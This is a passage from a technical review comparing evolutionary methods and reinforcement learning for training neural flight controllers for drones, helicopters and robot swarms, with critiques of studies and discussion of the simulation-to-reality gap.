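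Separate modules probably help because in a single network every hidden unit usually feeds every output, so a mutation that improves the response to a roll also changes the response to a yaw, usually for the worse. With a module for each, a mutation in one doesn't affect the other. The incremental steps probably help because an untrained helicopter crashes almost at once, even if parts of its controller are promising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one random network in 100 can control roll, one in 100 can control pitch, and the helicopter stays up only with both. A search for the whole controller has to test about 10,000 networks to find one that works. Two separate searches, each in a simulator that holds the other axis level, need to test about 200 in total.

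Modules can also be copies of one another, so evolution has fewer parameters to find. Togelius and Lucas built identical modules into controllers for Cellz, a simple game in which the agent's sensors are symmetrical, which significantly increased the speed of evolution and the final fitness. A quadrotor has a similar symmetry, because controlling pitch is nearly the same problem as controlling roll, rotated by 90 degrees.

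In all this work, a person decided how to divide the controller into modules. *Towards Understanding the Link Between Modularity and Performance in Neural Networks* (2022) lists two alternatives: adding an objective that favours modular networks during selection, or using a genome that encodes modules explicitly. Attitude control has little need for either, since engineers have long split that problem into nested loops.

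Shepherd and Tumer (2010), in *Robust Neuro-Control for A Micro Quadrotor*, followed the nested loops closely. Their controller for a 0.5 kg quadrotor has two stages. The lower stage turns a requested pitch, roll, yaw and vertical speed into rotor speeds. They developed it in four parts, one for each variable, then joined the parts and trained them further as a whole. The upper stage turns a requested position into requests for the lower stage. The controller recovered from disturbances more than ten times faster than a basic PID controller, and it flew stably with five times as much sensor noise and eight times as much actuator noise.

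Those margins are large, but they depend on how well the PID controller was tuned. Its tolerance of noise varies greatly with its gains, especially the D gain. Howard and Elfes later showed that an evolutionary search can also tune PID gains, and a fairer test would give both controllers the same search effort. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the neural network and how much from the tuning.

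*Neuroevolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Generalized Helicopter Control* (2009), by Rogier Koppejan and Shimon Whiteson, describes the simple evolutionary strategy that won the helicopter event at the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition. The event took place entirely in simulation, and the helicopter had to hover in wind that changed from run to run. Evolution was good at setting the controller's weights, but plain linear regression was faster and better at learning a model of how the helicopter responds to commands. Some of Koppejan and Whiteson's more complicated methods, which learned such a model first, could beat the winning entry, especially when the researchers built in what they already knew about helicopters.

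### One network and 37 million flights

*Design and Simulation of a Neuroevolutionary Controller for a Quadcopter Drone* (Mariani and Fiori, 2023) uses a single network instead of separate modules. The network takes 15 inputs describing the drone's position error, velocity, acceleration, attitude and rotation rate, and outputs four rotor speeds. It has hidden layers of 30, 16 and 8 units, with 1,148 weights and biases in total. Five further genes scale the inputs.

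The search ran for 250,000 generations with 150 candidates in each, and each flight lasted ten simulated seconds. That comes to as many as 37.5 million flights, or about 12 years of simulated flight. The search took less than three hours on average on an eight-core server.

The cost function adds up the distance from the target, plus penalties for tilting past 60 degrees and for crashing. A crashed drone stays where it fell and collects 200 penalty points a second until the ten seconds are over. A drone therefore can't improve its score by cutting its motors, as it could in the hovering example of the first section.

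To find out how difficult the training should be, Mariani and Fiori ran the search under soft, medium and harsh conditions, which differed in how fast and how far tilted the drone could start. The best controller from each search then flew the same 1,000 random paths of ten waypoints, each at most 10 metres from the one before.

When the drone only had to pass within a metre of a waypoint, the harshly trained controller never crashed. The softly trained one was faster, averaging 17.59 seconds per path, but crashed occasionally. The medium one was slower than both and crashed far more often. When the drone had to come within 10 centimetres, the harshly trained controller still finished its paths, while the other two finished none.

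Mariani and Fiori conclude that harsh training is necessary. That may be right, but they ran only one search per setting, and evolutionary searches vary from run to run. If harshness alone explained the results, the medium controller should have performed somewhere between the other two. Their explanation is that medium conditions are too mild to produce reliability but harsh enough to limit speed. The soft controller's zero exaggerates its failure. On the path they plotted, it hovered 12 centimetres from the first waypoint, two centimetres outside the limit, and never moved on.

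Still, a single network learned to fly without any modules. De Nardi and colleagues reported that modules were a precondition, but that probably depended on how many flights their search could run. With tens of millions of flights, a search can find the rare network that controls every axis at once.

The simulated drone knows its position and speed exactly, its rotors reach the commanded speed instantly, and it faces no wind or obstacles. Mariani and Fiori leave wind and sensor noise to future work. They tested no other type of controller on the 1,000 paths, so there is no baseline for the 17.59 seconds.

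### A better simulator and a much smaller search

Przychodzki and Niewiadomski (2023), in *Application of artificial neural networks and NEAT algorithm to control a quadcopter*, connected Gazebo, a detailed robot simulator, to Betaflight, a flight program that runs on real drones. Each network's four outputs represent the stick positions on a pilot's radio controller, and Betaflight's ordinary PID loops use these to control the motors.

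NEAT evolved 40 networks over 100 generations, for a total of 4,000 flights of at most 45 seconds each. One run took ten and a half hours on a two-processor server. Mariani and Fiori's simpler simulator ran more than 9,000 times as many flights in about a quarter of the time.

The experiment compared three activation functions, the nonlinear functions that the units apply to their inputs. With a steep S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−4.9x)), the number of drones that hovered near the target grew over the generations, and the best fitness passed 1,000. The best fitness was about 600 with an ordinary S-shaped curve and about 150 with a bell-shaped curve, with which no drones hovered stably.

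The fitness function sums eleven terms, and most of the points are for staying in the air. A drone that flies for 45 seconds without tipping too far or hitting anything earns 970 points before any credit for its position. A score above 1,000 is therefore weak evidence of a precise hover, and the count of successful drones is the better measure.

The inputs are a more serious problem. The network receives only acceleration and rotation rate, three numbers each, and not the drone's position. A drone drifting sideways at a steady speed produces almost the same readings as one that stays still. This does little harm in a simulator without wind, but outdoors a breeze would carry the drone away and these sensors would hardly register it. Przychodzki and Niewiadomski list adding wind and flying a physical drone as their next steps, and the wind test matters more than usual for this design.

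### Evolution and reinforcement learning on the same tasks

Neither of the 2023 studies trained a reinforcement-learning controller for comparison, and Shepherd and Tumer compared their evolved controller with a PID controller. The best-known controlled comparison of evolution with reinforcement learning is still that of Salimans and colleagues (2017), which used simulated robots that walk, hop and swim.

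"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" compares an evolution strategy with TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), a gradient-based reinforcement-learning method. Both methods trained identical networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. TRPO trained for 5 million simulation steps, and evolution matched its score on every task. Evolution needed about a third as many steps as TRPO on a swimming robot, about seven times as many on a one-legged hopper, and about eight times as many on a two-legged walker.

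They also compared evolution with another gradient method, A3C, on Atari video games, where the network is larger and takes the screen image as input. Evolution did better on 23 games and worse on 28. It used three to ten times as much data, but each step took about a third as much computation because the method needs no backpropagation and no second network to predict future reward. The evolutionary runs took an hour on 720 processor cores, while the published A3C results had taken a day.

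The better method depends on whether one counts steps or elapsed time. Reinforcement learning has the advantage on the harder tasks when steps are slow, as they are in Gazebo or on a real drone, but evolution can finish first when steps are fast and many processors are available. TRPO and A3C are also old, so a comparison with current methods would probably favor evolution less.

For quadrotors, only a crude comparison is possible. Mariani and Fiori's evolutionary search took up to 18.75 billion simulation steps, about 94 times the 200 million used for the reinforcement-learning run in *Leveling the Playing Field*. The tasks, networks and simulators all differ, and nobody tried to reduce the number of steps in the evolutionary search. But a gap this large is consistent with reinforcement learning getting more information from each flight.

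### What one flight teaches

In a 16-second racing flight, a network that sets the motors 500 times a second makes 8,000 decisions. An evolutionary search reduces these to one score. A search that ranks 100 candidates uses only their order, which carries at most 525 bits of information, or about five bits per flight.

Reinforcement learning takes something from each decision. The basic update is

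g = Σ Aₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ the command the network gave, and π the probability it had assigned to that command. The symbol ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to every weight, which backpropagation supplies. Aₜ is the advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected. A second network, the critic, provides the expectation. Suppose the critic predicts 40 points for the rest of the flight. The drone gives its command and earns 1 point, and the critic now predicts 41. The advantage is 1 + 41 − 40 = 2, so the update makes that command more likely in that state. Every other command in the flight has its own advantage.

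How much this helps depends on the reward. Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025), in *SkyDreamer*, train a racing drone with a reward that includes a progress term:

progress = (distance to the next gate one step ago) − (distance now)

Added up on the way to a gate, these terms reduce to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. An evolutionary search that uses the total receives only this difference. Reinforcement learning receives each term as it occurs, so it can distinguish a good turn in the third second from a bad one in the ninth. Most of this advantage would disappear if the only reward came at the end of the flight.

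The number of weights also matters. Backpropagation computes the gradient for every weight in one pass, while the squared error of an evolutionary estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, according to Kaya and Hashemi's formula. Evolution can still work despite this error for a controller with a thousand weights and 15 clean numbers as input, but a network that takes camera images as input has far more weights.

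The same reasoning explains Koppejan and Whiteson's result with linear regression. Each time step shows how the helicopter actually responded, which is the correct answer for a model predicting that response. A method that ignores these answers and uses only a total score will be slow.

### How the champion-beating drones learned

In October 2026 several news outlets reported that an autonomous drone had beaten three former human world champions. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) trained the drone's controller with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that succeeded TRPO and limits how far each update can change the network's behaviour.

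The race took place in Abu Dhabi on 11 and 12 April 2025, and *Science Robotics* published the study on 14 October 2026, according to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, dates the race to November 2025, which contradicts the team's own account. Live Science also writes that the drone had no preloaded map of the course. It did have a flight plan with the gate positions.

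The drone weighs 966 grams and carries one camera. A vision network detects the gates, and an estimator combines these detections with inertial sensor readings to work out the drone's position, speed and attitude. The control network, with three layers of 64 units, turns that estimate into motor commands 500 times a second, with no PID loops in between. Bahnam and colleagues trained it in a simplified simulator. For most of their networks, they varied nearly every physical parameter by 30% or more. They got the fastest network by retraining the second-fastest, so incremental training is useful in reinforcement learning too.

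The best run covered two laps of eleven gates in 16.56 seconds and reached a top speed of about 100 km/h. The drone beat a human champion in each of three knockout rounds. The published results list no finishing times for those three opponents, or for the drone in the final, so these were not close finishes between two completed runs. One of the beaten pilots completed a later heat in 19.71 seconds.

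Faster networks were less reliable. The network that won the time trial for autonomous drones finished five of its seven real flights, and a faulty acceleration reading caused both crashes. The most cautious network took about 23 seconds and finished 38 of 43. In simulation, all of the networks finished about 90% of their flights. The simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates badly, mainly because it did not reproduce the vision system's errors. This casts doubt on crash figures from the simulation-only studies, such as "no crashes in 1,000 paths".

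*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a rival system in the same championship that planned its path explicitly instead of using reinforcement learning. It won podium places and reached 43.2 km/h in the time trial, less than half the winner's speed. The two systems also differed in their vision and state estimation, so the gap cannot be attributed to the controller alone.

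The Delft team chose Bayesian optimisation over evolution even when they needed a search that uses only a score. After a crash or repair, the camera often sat at a slightly different angle, which they had to find again from recorded flight data. They mention that evolutionary algorithms can tune such parameters, but they used Bayesian optimisation because it gives good results with few samples. It builds a statistical model of the score and uses that model to pick each new trial, and it needed 40 trials for this task.

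SkyDreamer, from the same laboratory, works without a separate position estimator. It takes in the measured rotation rates and motor speeds, along with a 64-by-64-pixel black-and-white image in which another network has marked the gates. It outputs four motor commands. Verraest and colleagues trained it with a version of DreamerV3, a model-based reinforcement-learning method. Such a method first trains a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. It then trains the controller on the model's predictions, here in stretches of 16 steps, or 0.18 seconds.

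This method learns even more from each flight than PPO does. During training, the simulator supplies the drone's true position, speed, camera angle and physical parameters 90 times a second, and the world model has to reproduce these dozens of values each time. Romero, Shenai and colleagues (2025), in *Dream to Fly*, had already used DreamerV3 to learn racing from camera pixels. They found that PPO and a similar method, SAC, were inefficient at this and tended to struggle. In their real flights, however, a motion-capture system tracked the drone and a computer rendered the images. SkyDreamer flew with its own camera and onboard computer, at up to 21 metres a second and 6 g. Verraest and colleagues call its performance "likely" champion-level, although it has not raced against champions.

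Controllers trained with gradient methods also exploit flaws in simulators. In simulation, SkyDreamer's controllers often learned to switch the motors between fully on and fully off. This doesn't damage simulated motors, but real ones overheat or burn out, so Verraest and colleagues had to penalize abrupt changes in commands.

By the end of 2026, the fastest learned flight controllers had been trained by reinforcement learning. The introduction to Emami and colleagues' textbook reflects this, organising neural flight control around adaptive control and reinforcement learning and mentioning evolutionary algorithms only in passing. Evolution might also have trained the Abu Dhabi controller, since its roughly 10,000 weights are not too many for an evolution strategy and simulated flights take little compute. But no evolved controller in the studies above comes near its performance.

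### Where evolution still has a case

Spiking networks, such as the Delft landing controller, are probably the best example, because a spike has no useful derivative. Evolution is no longer the only option for training them, since researchers can now substitute a smooth curve for the spike during backpropagation, but it is still convenient because it needs no such substitute.

The structure of a network also has no derivative, because a connection either exists or does not. In a separate experiment, Mariani and Fiori showed that the choice of structure matters. They evolved three networks, with 524, 1,148 and 5,732 weights and biases, for 200,000 generations each. The smallest crashed or stalled in every test set. The largest succeeded when it had to pass within a metre of each waypoint, but was unreliable at half a metre. The middle one did best. They had picked all three sizes by hand,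 whereas NEAT would have searched for the size itself. It is unknown whether NEAT would have found a better one, and the hopper comparison by Wang and colleagues, in which NEAT did better, does not settle this.

Evolution can also change a machine's body and its controller together. In Karl Sims's *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), simulated animals evolved limbs and neural circuits that let them swim, walk and jump. This approach is appealing for drones because the best controller and the best motor positions depend on each other. There is less evidence that it works for aircraft. Mariani and Fiori cite a solar-powered aeroplane whose designers used an evolutionary algorithm to shape the wing, but that example involves only the body.

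Hybrid methods are the most active area. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (Díez and Aznar, 2026) uses each method for the part it does well. Its simulated wheeled robots have one camera each, cannot communicate, and must explore a university corridor. Gradient training on 45,225 images teaches a network to compress each camera picture into 32 numbers. Gradient training also teaches the controller from labelled examples when to go forward, turn or stop. Evolution then adjusts the controller's 3,704 weights, with several robots in the corridor at once.

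The score is a reinforcement-learning reward that gives 5 points for moving forward and half a point for turning, and deducts 1 point for stopping and 10 for a collision. The search tests 32 controllers in each of 2,000 generations. Each episode ends at a collision or at a step limit, which rises from 500 to 4,500 over the search, so the total is at most about 160 million steps. Díez and Aznar call pre-training mandatory, because nearly all controllers with random weights would do equally badly, leaving few differences for selection to act on. De Nardi and colleagues had divided their helicopter task into stages twenty years earlier, quite possibly for the same reason.

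They compared two evolution strategies, CMA-ES and the cross-entropy method. The cross-entropy method keeps the best candidates and draws the next generation from their average and spread, with a separate spread for each weight. Its robots visited 36% more regions of the building than those trained with CMA-ES, which may be due to the size of the problem. With 3,704 weights, CMA-ES has to estimate a covariance matrix of 6.9 million different numbers from the 64,000 episodes in the whole search, while the cross-entropy method has to estimate only 3,704 spreads.

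The best controller explored about as well as a simple hand-designed one that steered by laser distance sensors, and it used 31% less energy on average. That is a good result for a robot with a cheap camera, but it does not show that evolution was the right tool for the last stage. Díez and Aznar write that evolution outperforms gradient-based alternatives in such a small parameter space, but they did not run PPO. They expected it to do badly with no communication between robots and so little visual information, and they thought the comparison would be unfair.

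This is unconvincing, because a comparison is supposed to show whether a method performs poorly under the conditions of interest. Their main argument against gradient methods is that these struggle when rewards are rare, but their own reward function gives points at every step. They also cite a 2021 study in which Batra and colleagues used PPO, a gradient method, to train a drone swarm in simulation without central control, then flew the trained controllers on small real quadrotors.

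## Tests of evolved controllers on real aircraft and robots

Few evolved flight controllers have been tested outside simulation. Hagenaars and colleagues tested several landing networks from the same simulator in real flight. These tests are informative because the networks produced quite different results.

### The Delft landings

Each real landing began about 4 metres above the ground and ended at 10 centimetres. The network ran on the drone's own processor, while a motion-capture system guided the drone horizontally.

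One of the networks, which had 20 hidden units, landed the simulated drone in 5 to 6 seconds, mostly gently. The real drone landed in 2 to 3 seconds and hit the ground harder.

The trouble came from how this network set its thrust. With its evolved settings, a single output spike immediately raised the command to its maximum of 0.5 g upwards, and without further spikes the command immediately fell almost to its minimum of −0.8 g. The network therefore controlled its descent by switching rapidly between the two extremes. Holding a steady speed required the maximum command about 62% of the time, since 62% of 0.5 g roughly cancels 38% of 0.8 g.

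Rapid switching between motor commands works in the simulator because a simulated motor closes a fixed share of the gap to its command at each step, whether it is speeding up or slowing down. The average thrust therefore matches the average command however fast the network switches. Real motors could not follow the switching, so the drone accelerated less than the network had commanded and braked too little.

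Hagenaars and colleagues varied the motor lag from landing to landing, but they simulated every motor with the same simple equation. Domain randomisation of this kind protects a controller against errors in an equation's parameters, but not if the equation itself is wrong. The score did not penalise the switching, because controllers that switched landed the drone well in every version of the simulator.

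For the next networks, the team limited how far mutation could change the decay and scaling factors, so that the thrust command would fall more slowly. Under these limits, a network with one hidden unit evolved to use many intermediate thrust settings in a narrower range, but a network with no hidden units still swung across the full range and landed hard.

The team compared these two networks with three other controllers, using ten real landings for each. One was a non-spiking network with eight hidden units, which Scheper and de Croon (2020) had evolved for the same task in *Evolution of robust high speed optical-flow-based landing for autonomous MAVs*. The other two were proportional controllers, whose thrust rises linearly with the error in divergence (descent speed divided by height).

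| Controller | Landing time (s) | Touchdown speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking network, one hidden unit | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Spiking network, no hidden units | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary evolved network | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| Proportional controller, slow | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Proportional controller, fast | 1.9 | 1.2 |

None of these landings is violent, since touching down at 1 metre a second is like being dropped from 5 centimetres. The network with one hidden unit landed sooner and more softly than the ordinary evolved network. It took half a second longer than the slow proportional controller but landed much more softly.

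The team derived both proportional controllers from the evolved networks by copying the slope and offset of the networks' responses. The comparison therefore shows the effect of the networks' curved response relative to a linear one. It gives little evidence of how the networks would perform against a conventional controller tuned for the task.

Even with the best network, the drone oscillated just above the ground. Adding 0.1 metres per second to its speed changes the divergence by 0.025 per second at 4 metres and by 0.5 per second at 20 centimetres, so a controller with a fixed response reacts twenty times as strongly at the lower height. Hagenaars and colleagues found that evolved networks can postpone these oscillations but not remove them.

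### A flapping drone and a window

The DelFly Explorer is a 20-gram drone with flapping wings and a 4-gram stereo camera. In *Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics*, Scheper, Tijmons and colleagues (2014) evolved a controller that makes the drone search a room for an open window and fly through. The controller was a behaviour tree, a readable tree of conditions and actions, instead of a neural network. It controlled only the direction of flight.

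After 150 generations and some pruning, the best tree had eight nodes. In effect, it drifts gently to the right, turns hard right when a wall is near, and turns moderately left when a window is in view. A hand-designed tree, about three times as large, steered to keep the window in the centre of the picture and could turn away from walls in either direction. In 250 simulated flights, the evolved tree got through the window 88% of the time and the hand-designed one 82%.

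Neither tree worked at first on the real DelFly. Nobody had an accurate model of the aircraft's aerodynamics, so the simulator used a rough model of an earlier DelFly, based on its designers' intuition. The real aircraft could turn within half a metre, compared with 1.25 metres in simulation, and responded to commands more than twice as fast. Light drafts near the window pushed it sideways. The real room was also 5 metres across instead of the simulated 8.

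Scheper and colleagues began by adjusting only the final approach, which didn't help because the approach depended on how the aircraft had turned away from the walls. They then tried to make every part of the flight resemble the simulated one. For the evolved tree, they relaxed the threshold for detecting a window, started the wall turn at about 2.5 metres instead of 4, and widened the turn. Tuning this tree took three flights of about three minutes each, compared with eight flights for the larger hand-designed tree.

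After these changes, each tree made 26 test flights. The evolved tree succeeded in 54% of them and the hand-designed tree in 46%. A person controlled the altitude throughout. (Howard later gave 46% as the evolved tree's real-world result before adjustment, but that figure belongs to the hand-designed tree.)

The 54% score therefore came from an evolved tree that an engineer had repaired. The repair was possible because an engineer can read the tree and find the node that decides when a wall is too close, which is not possible with a list of network weights.

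The simulator did predict how the hand-designed tree would fail. That tree sometimes got trapped in corners in simulation, and it did so in four of the 26 real flights. The evolved tree never got trapped in corners, and typically failed by turning into the edge of the window.

### What a few flights can settle

In the DelFly test, the evolved tree succeeded on 14 flights and the other tree on 12. One more failure for the evolved tree and one more success for the other would have produced a tie, so the test does not show which tree is better.

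A few flights are enough to reveal a large gap between simulation and reality, as when the unadjusted trees could not find the window or the 20-unit landing network came down in half the expected time. One good flight also proves that a behaviour is possible on real hardware. But ten clean landings reveal little about rare failures, since a controller that crashes on average once in twenty landings would complete ten in a row more often than not.

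The tests also covered a narrow range of conditions. The landing drone flew indoors with motion capture to keep it in place, and the DelFly flew in one square room with newspapers on the walls to give its cameras texture. Scheper and colleagues say their evolved tree seems specialised for square rooms with the window in the middle of a wall. More flights in the same room would have measured its success rate there more precisely, but would not have shown how well it would work in a corridor.

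### Twenty ground robots and nine evolutionary methods

Ground robots are cheaper than aircraft to test in large numbers. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (2021), Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues evolved controllers for swarms of 20 e-pucks, two-wheeled robots 7 centimetres across. All the robots in a swarm run the same network, which turns readings of nearby obstacles, light, floor colour and neighbouring robots into two wheel speeds.

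The swarms had five missions: to gather on either of two black patches, to cross the arena and gather on a single patch, to make round trips between food and a nest, to gather in a walled shelter, and to pass through a gate in the right direction.

Hasselmann and colleagues compared nine versions of neuroevolution. Four used NEAT, two used CMA-ES and two used xNES, a close relative of CMA-ES. The ninth, EvoStick, is a plain evolutionary algorithm that relies on mutation alone. The team ran each version ten times on each mission, using 200,000 simulation runs each time. They then loaded the resulting 450 neural controllers onto the real robots unchanged.

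In simulation, the networks scored about as highly as Chocolate, a method that does not use neural networks, and sometimes higher. On the real robots, all nine versions did only marginally better than a random walk, in which each robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle and then turns by a random amount. The small differences seen between the nine in simulation also disappeared, so the sophistication of CMA-ES and NEAT gave no advantage.

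The videos and tracks show some of what went wrong. Simulated robots slide off walls and one another, while real ones tend to get stuck, so the real swarms bunched against the walls. Real e-pucks also differ slightly in their sensors and motors. The robots circled in an orderly way in simulation, but some of the real robots' circles were squashed and irregular.

Hasselmann and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. A flexible model overfits when it fits accidental details of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. Here the examples are simulated runs, and the accidental details are quirks of the simulator, such as slippery walls.

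They support this explanation with two comparisons. The random walk, which involves no optimisation, scored about the same in simulation and in reality, suggesting that the simulator is reasonably faithful. Chocolate used the same simulator and the same number of simulation runs, but its scores fell much less. It builds a controller from six ready-made behaviours, such as moving towards light, and six conditions for switching between them, such as a black floor. The search only combines and tunes these parts, so it cannot produce a new way of moving that works only where walls are slippery.

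Overfitting is a plausible explanation, but neither comparison settles the matter. A random walk hardly depends on precise movement, so it might score the same even in a fairly poor simulator. Chocolate has fewer options than a network, but its behaviours were also written by people who knew how such robots work, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a smaller search space from the benefit of that knowledge. The difference matters because Hasselmann and colleagues favour constraining neural networks with general techniques, such as stopping the search early, which restrict the network without adding any knowledge of the robot.

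### How far off the simulator's predictions were

Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, measured the gap across 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, all for swarms of e-pucks. For each controller they calculated

error = ((predicted score − real score) / real score)²

The median error was almost 26 for neuroevolution, 0.1 for modular methods such as Chocolate, and 0.08 for controllers designed by people. The square roots of these medians give the typical gap between the predicted and real scores, which was about five times the real score for evolved networks and roughly 30% of it for the other two groups.

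The researchers also ran every controller in a second simulation model with different settings, because a controller that depends on the quirks of one model should lose its advantage in another. For evolved networks, the median error in predicting real scores fell from almost 26 to 1. An error of 1 still means that the prediction was off by as much as the real score. An earlier study had chosen the second model's settings to reproduce a performance drop seen on real robots, so an arbitrary second model might help less. Still, a second simulator looks worthwhile as an easy way to screen controllers before a first flight.

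Ranking controllers was even harder. Given two controllers from the same study, the original simulator correctly predicted which did better in reality in 47% of 43,520 pairs, and the second model in 54%. Both are close to the 50% expected from guessing. These were finished controllers, many with similar real scores, and a simulator can surely distinguish a working controller from a very poor one early in a search. But in the last generations, when the candidates all score well, selection may be nearly random with respect to real performance.

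### Noise and minimal simulations

The usual remedy is domain randomisation, often with added noise. If the motor lag varies between trials, for example, a controller that relies on one particular lag will do badly in some trials, so selection will favour controllers that cope with the whole range of lags. Scheper and colleagues point out that noisy scores require more simulated flights, and that the engineer has to know roughly where the simulator is wrong to choose the right kind and amount of noise.

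Randomisation during training has had mixed results. All nine neuroevolution methods in the swarm study used noise and random starting positions, but their networks still failed on the real robots. Bahnam and colleagues' racing drone flew well after training with widely varied physics. None of these teams tested the same design with and without randomisation, so their results do not isolate its effect.

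Nick Jakobi took the idea further in the 1990s with what he called minimal simulations. The engineer lists the few features of the world that the task needs and models only those, as simply as possible. Everything else in the simulator varies at random between trials, so a controller that relies on it cannot score well consistently. The necessary features also vary, by enough to cover the errors in the simple model.

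Jakobi, in *Running Across the Reality Gap*, applied this to a robot with eight legs and sixteen motors. A full simulation would have to work out what happens when legs collide or the belly drags along the ground. Jakobi left all of that out, because a robot that walks properly never gets into those situations. His model has one rule for the speed of each side of the robot:

speed of one side = Σ (horizontal movement of a leg × how near that leg is to the ground)

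where the nearness runs from 0 to 1. If two legs move forwards by 0.1 at a nearness of 0.8, and two move backwards by 0.1 at a nearness of 0.2, the side moves forwards by 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. As physics this is absurd, since a leg in the air contributes to the speed. But a controller gets the highest score by pressing down the legs that move the right way and lifting the others, which is how a real robot has to walk. Penalties for toppling and for dragging the belly discourage the rest.

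The search took about 3,500 generations to find reliable controllers, each with 177 evolved numbers. It ran for 14 hours on a workstation of the time and simulated more than 11 weeks of walking. Jakobi writes that the real robot walked satisfactorily, turned away from obstacles and backed off when it bumped into something. He gives no measurements of the real walk because the robot had no sensors to record its leg movements. He did not need to add random variation in this experiment, because the simple model was close enough wherever the robot walked well.

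The Delft landing simulator, with its three update rules, takes a similar approach. The method is vulnerable because the engineer has to predict which features a successful controller will use. At Delft, nobody had planned for the motors' detailed response to matter, but rapid switching made it important.

### Selecting controllers that transfer

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux proposed making transfer to the real robot a goal of the search. As Scheper and colleagues describe the method, selection trades off a controller's simulated score against an estimate of how differently it would behave on the robot than in simulation. Occasional tests on the robot during the search measure this difference for individual controllers, and a statistical model uses the results to predict it for similar ones.

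In a made-up example, one landing network scores 95 in simulation by switching its thrust rapidly, and another scores 85 with smooth commands. In one real flight each, they score 50 and 82. The model now predicts a large gap between simulated and real scores for any network that switches rapidly, so the search moves towards smoother ones, even though nobody has identified what is wrong with the simulated motors.

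The method needs a robot available throughout the search, and it avoids any behaviour that the simulator models badly, including some that might work very well in reality. Hasselmann and colleagues knew of no one who had applied it to a swarm, and the Delft teams did not use it for their drones. No one has yet measured its effect on an evolved flight controller.

### Giving the network less to control

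Changing the network's outputs has the clearest measured effect on aircraft. In *Abstraction, Sensory-Motor Coordination, and the Reality Gap in Evolutionary Robotics*, Scheper and de Croon (2017) evolved two networks for the same task, in which three Parrot quadrotors had to form a triangle with sides of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3 metres, with no drone assigned to a particular corner. One network commanded changes in rotor speed, while the other commanded a velocity, which a conventional control loop achieved by adjusting the motors.

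| | Rotor-speed network | Velocity network |
|---|---|---|
| Time to evolve | 18 hours | 30 minutes |
| Success in simulation | 79% | 84% |
| Average error in simulation | 1.9 cm | 2.2 cm |
| Result on real drones | lost stability at once | formed the triangle, 3.4 cm error |

The rotor-speed network and the velocity network performed about equally well in simulation. On the real drones, the rotor-speed network exceeded its 20-degree tilt limit soon after it took control, and Scheper and de Croon had difficulty finding out why. The velocity network formed the triangle even though the drones disturbed one another with their downwash, which the simulator did not include.

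The conventional loop makes the difference because it measures the drone's actual velocity and keeps correcting until that matches the command. An error in the simulated mass or drag therefore mostly disappears before it can affect the network, but the aircraft still reaches the requested velocity a little late or overshoots it. Scheper and de Croon tested in simulation how much of this the network could tolerate. It succeeded in 96% of trials with a response like that of the real drones, and in more than 85% when the response was about four and a half times slower, but it always failed when the slow response also oscillated strongly.

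They leave open whether networks can control rotors directly. They had varied the constants in their simulator by only 5%, and they suggest that a better model or a recurrent network might have closed the gap. The racing drones in the previous section show that direct control is possible, since their networks command the motors themselves. With the safer design, the network can never fly the aircraft better than the control loop underneath it allows.

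Simplified inputs help for the same reason. In their landing study, Scheper and de Croon gave the network a calculated divergence instead of camera pixels. They then flew evolved networks with an ordinary camera and with an event camera, whose pixels register only changes in brightness. The networks transferred almost seamlessly, even though both cameras performed quite differently from the simulated sensor. The DelFly team came to a similar view about outputs. They wrote that, in hindsight, the tree should have commanded a rate of turn and left the rudder to a control loop.

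### Networks that adapt in flight

A controller could also correct itself after it leaves the simulator. In *Towards Crossing the Reality Gap with Evolved Plastic Neurocontrollers*, Qiu, Garratt and colleagues (2020) evolved spiking networks that hold a six-rotor drone at a set height. NEAT first found the wiring and starting weights. A second search evolved two numbers for each connection, which determine how its weight changes with the activity of the two units it joins. The weights therefore keep changing during flight, without feedback from a score.

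Qiu and colleagues evolved the networks on a crude model, in which vertical acceleration is a weighted sum of thrust and vertical speed, then tested them in a much more detailed simulation of the drone. In that simulation, the adaptive networks averaged a fitness of 0.9298, compared with 0.9169 for the fixed ones, and did better in nine runs out of ten. Fitness is 1 minus the average normalised error in height, so adaptation reduced the error by about 16%.

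Adaptation improved the networks' scores in both simulators, but it did not reduce the drop from the crude model to the detailed simulation, which was already tiny. The fixed networks scored 0.9189 on the crude model and lost 0.002 in the move, while the adaptive ones scored 0.9349 and lost 0.005. Qiu and colleagues did not fly the real drone in this study, though they were preparing to.

They also copied the best adaptation rule into other networks. The rule improved networks that already flew nearly as well as the best one, but made poor ones worse. This is worrying in an aircraft because damage or an unexpected load could make a good network fly poorly just when it needs to adapt.

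### Evolving on the aircraft itself

The most direct way to avoid simulator errors is to test every candidate controller on the real aircraft. Gongora, Passow and Hopgood (2009), in *Robustness analysis of evolutionary controller tuning using real systems*, did this to tune the PID controllers of an indoor helicopter weighing about 210 grams. For the heading controller, they fixed the helicopter to a turntable, pushed it 90 degrees off course in each direction and measured how well it recovered. Each test took 20 seconds and the motors needed another 20 to cool, so a typical run of 20 candidates and 30 generations, or 600 tests, takes nearly seven hours.

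For the height controller, the helicopter climbed on a light stand, with springs to cancel the stand's weight. This setup had no cooling fan because the helicopter's height sensor would have detected it.

Howard and Elfes used a more general testbed at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. Nylon wires tie the aircraft to a padded floor so that it can't flip over, and a cable supplies power. An overhead camera tracks its position, and an oscillating fan blows air at about 5 metres a second. Software ends a flight if the aircraft tilts, spins or moves too fast, or draws too much current. The testbed can run unattended for more than a week.

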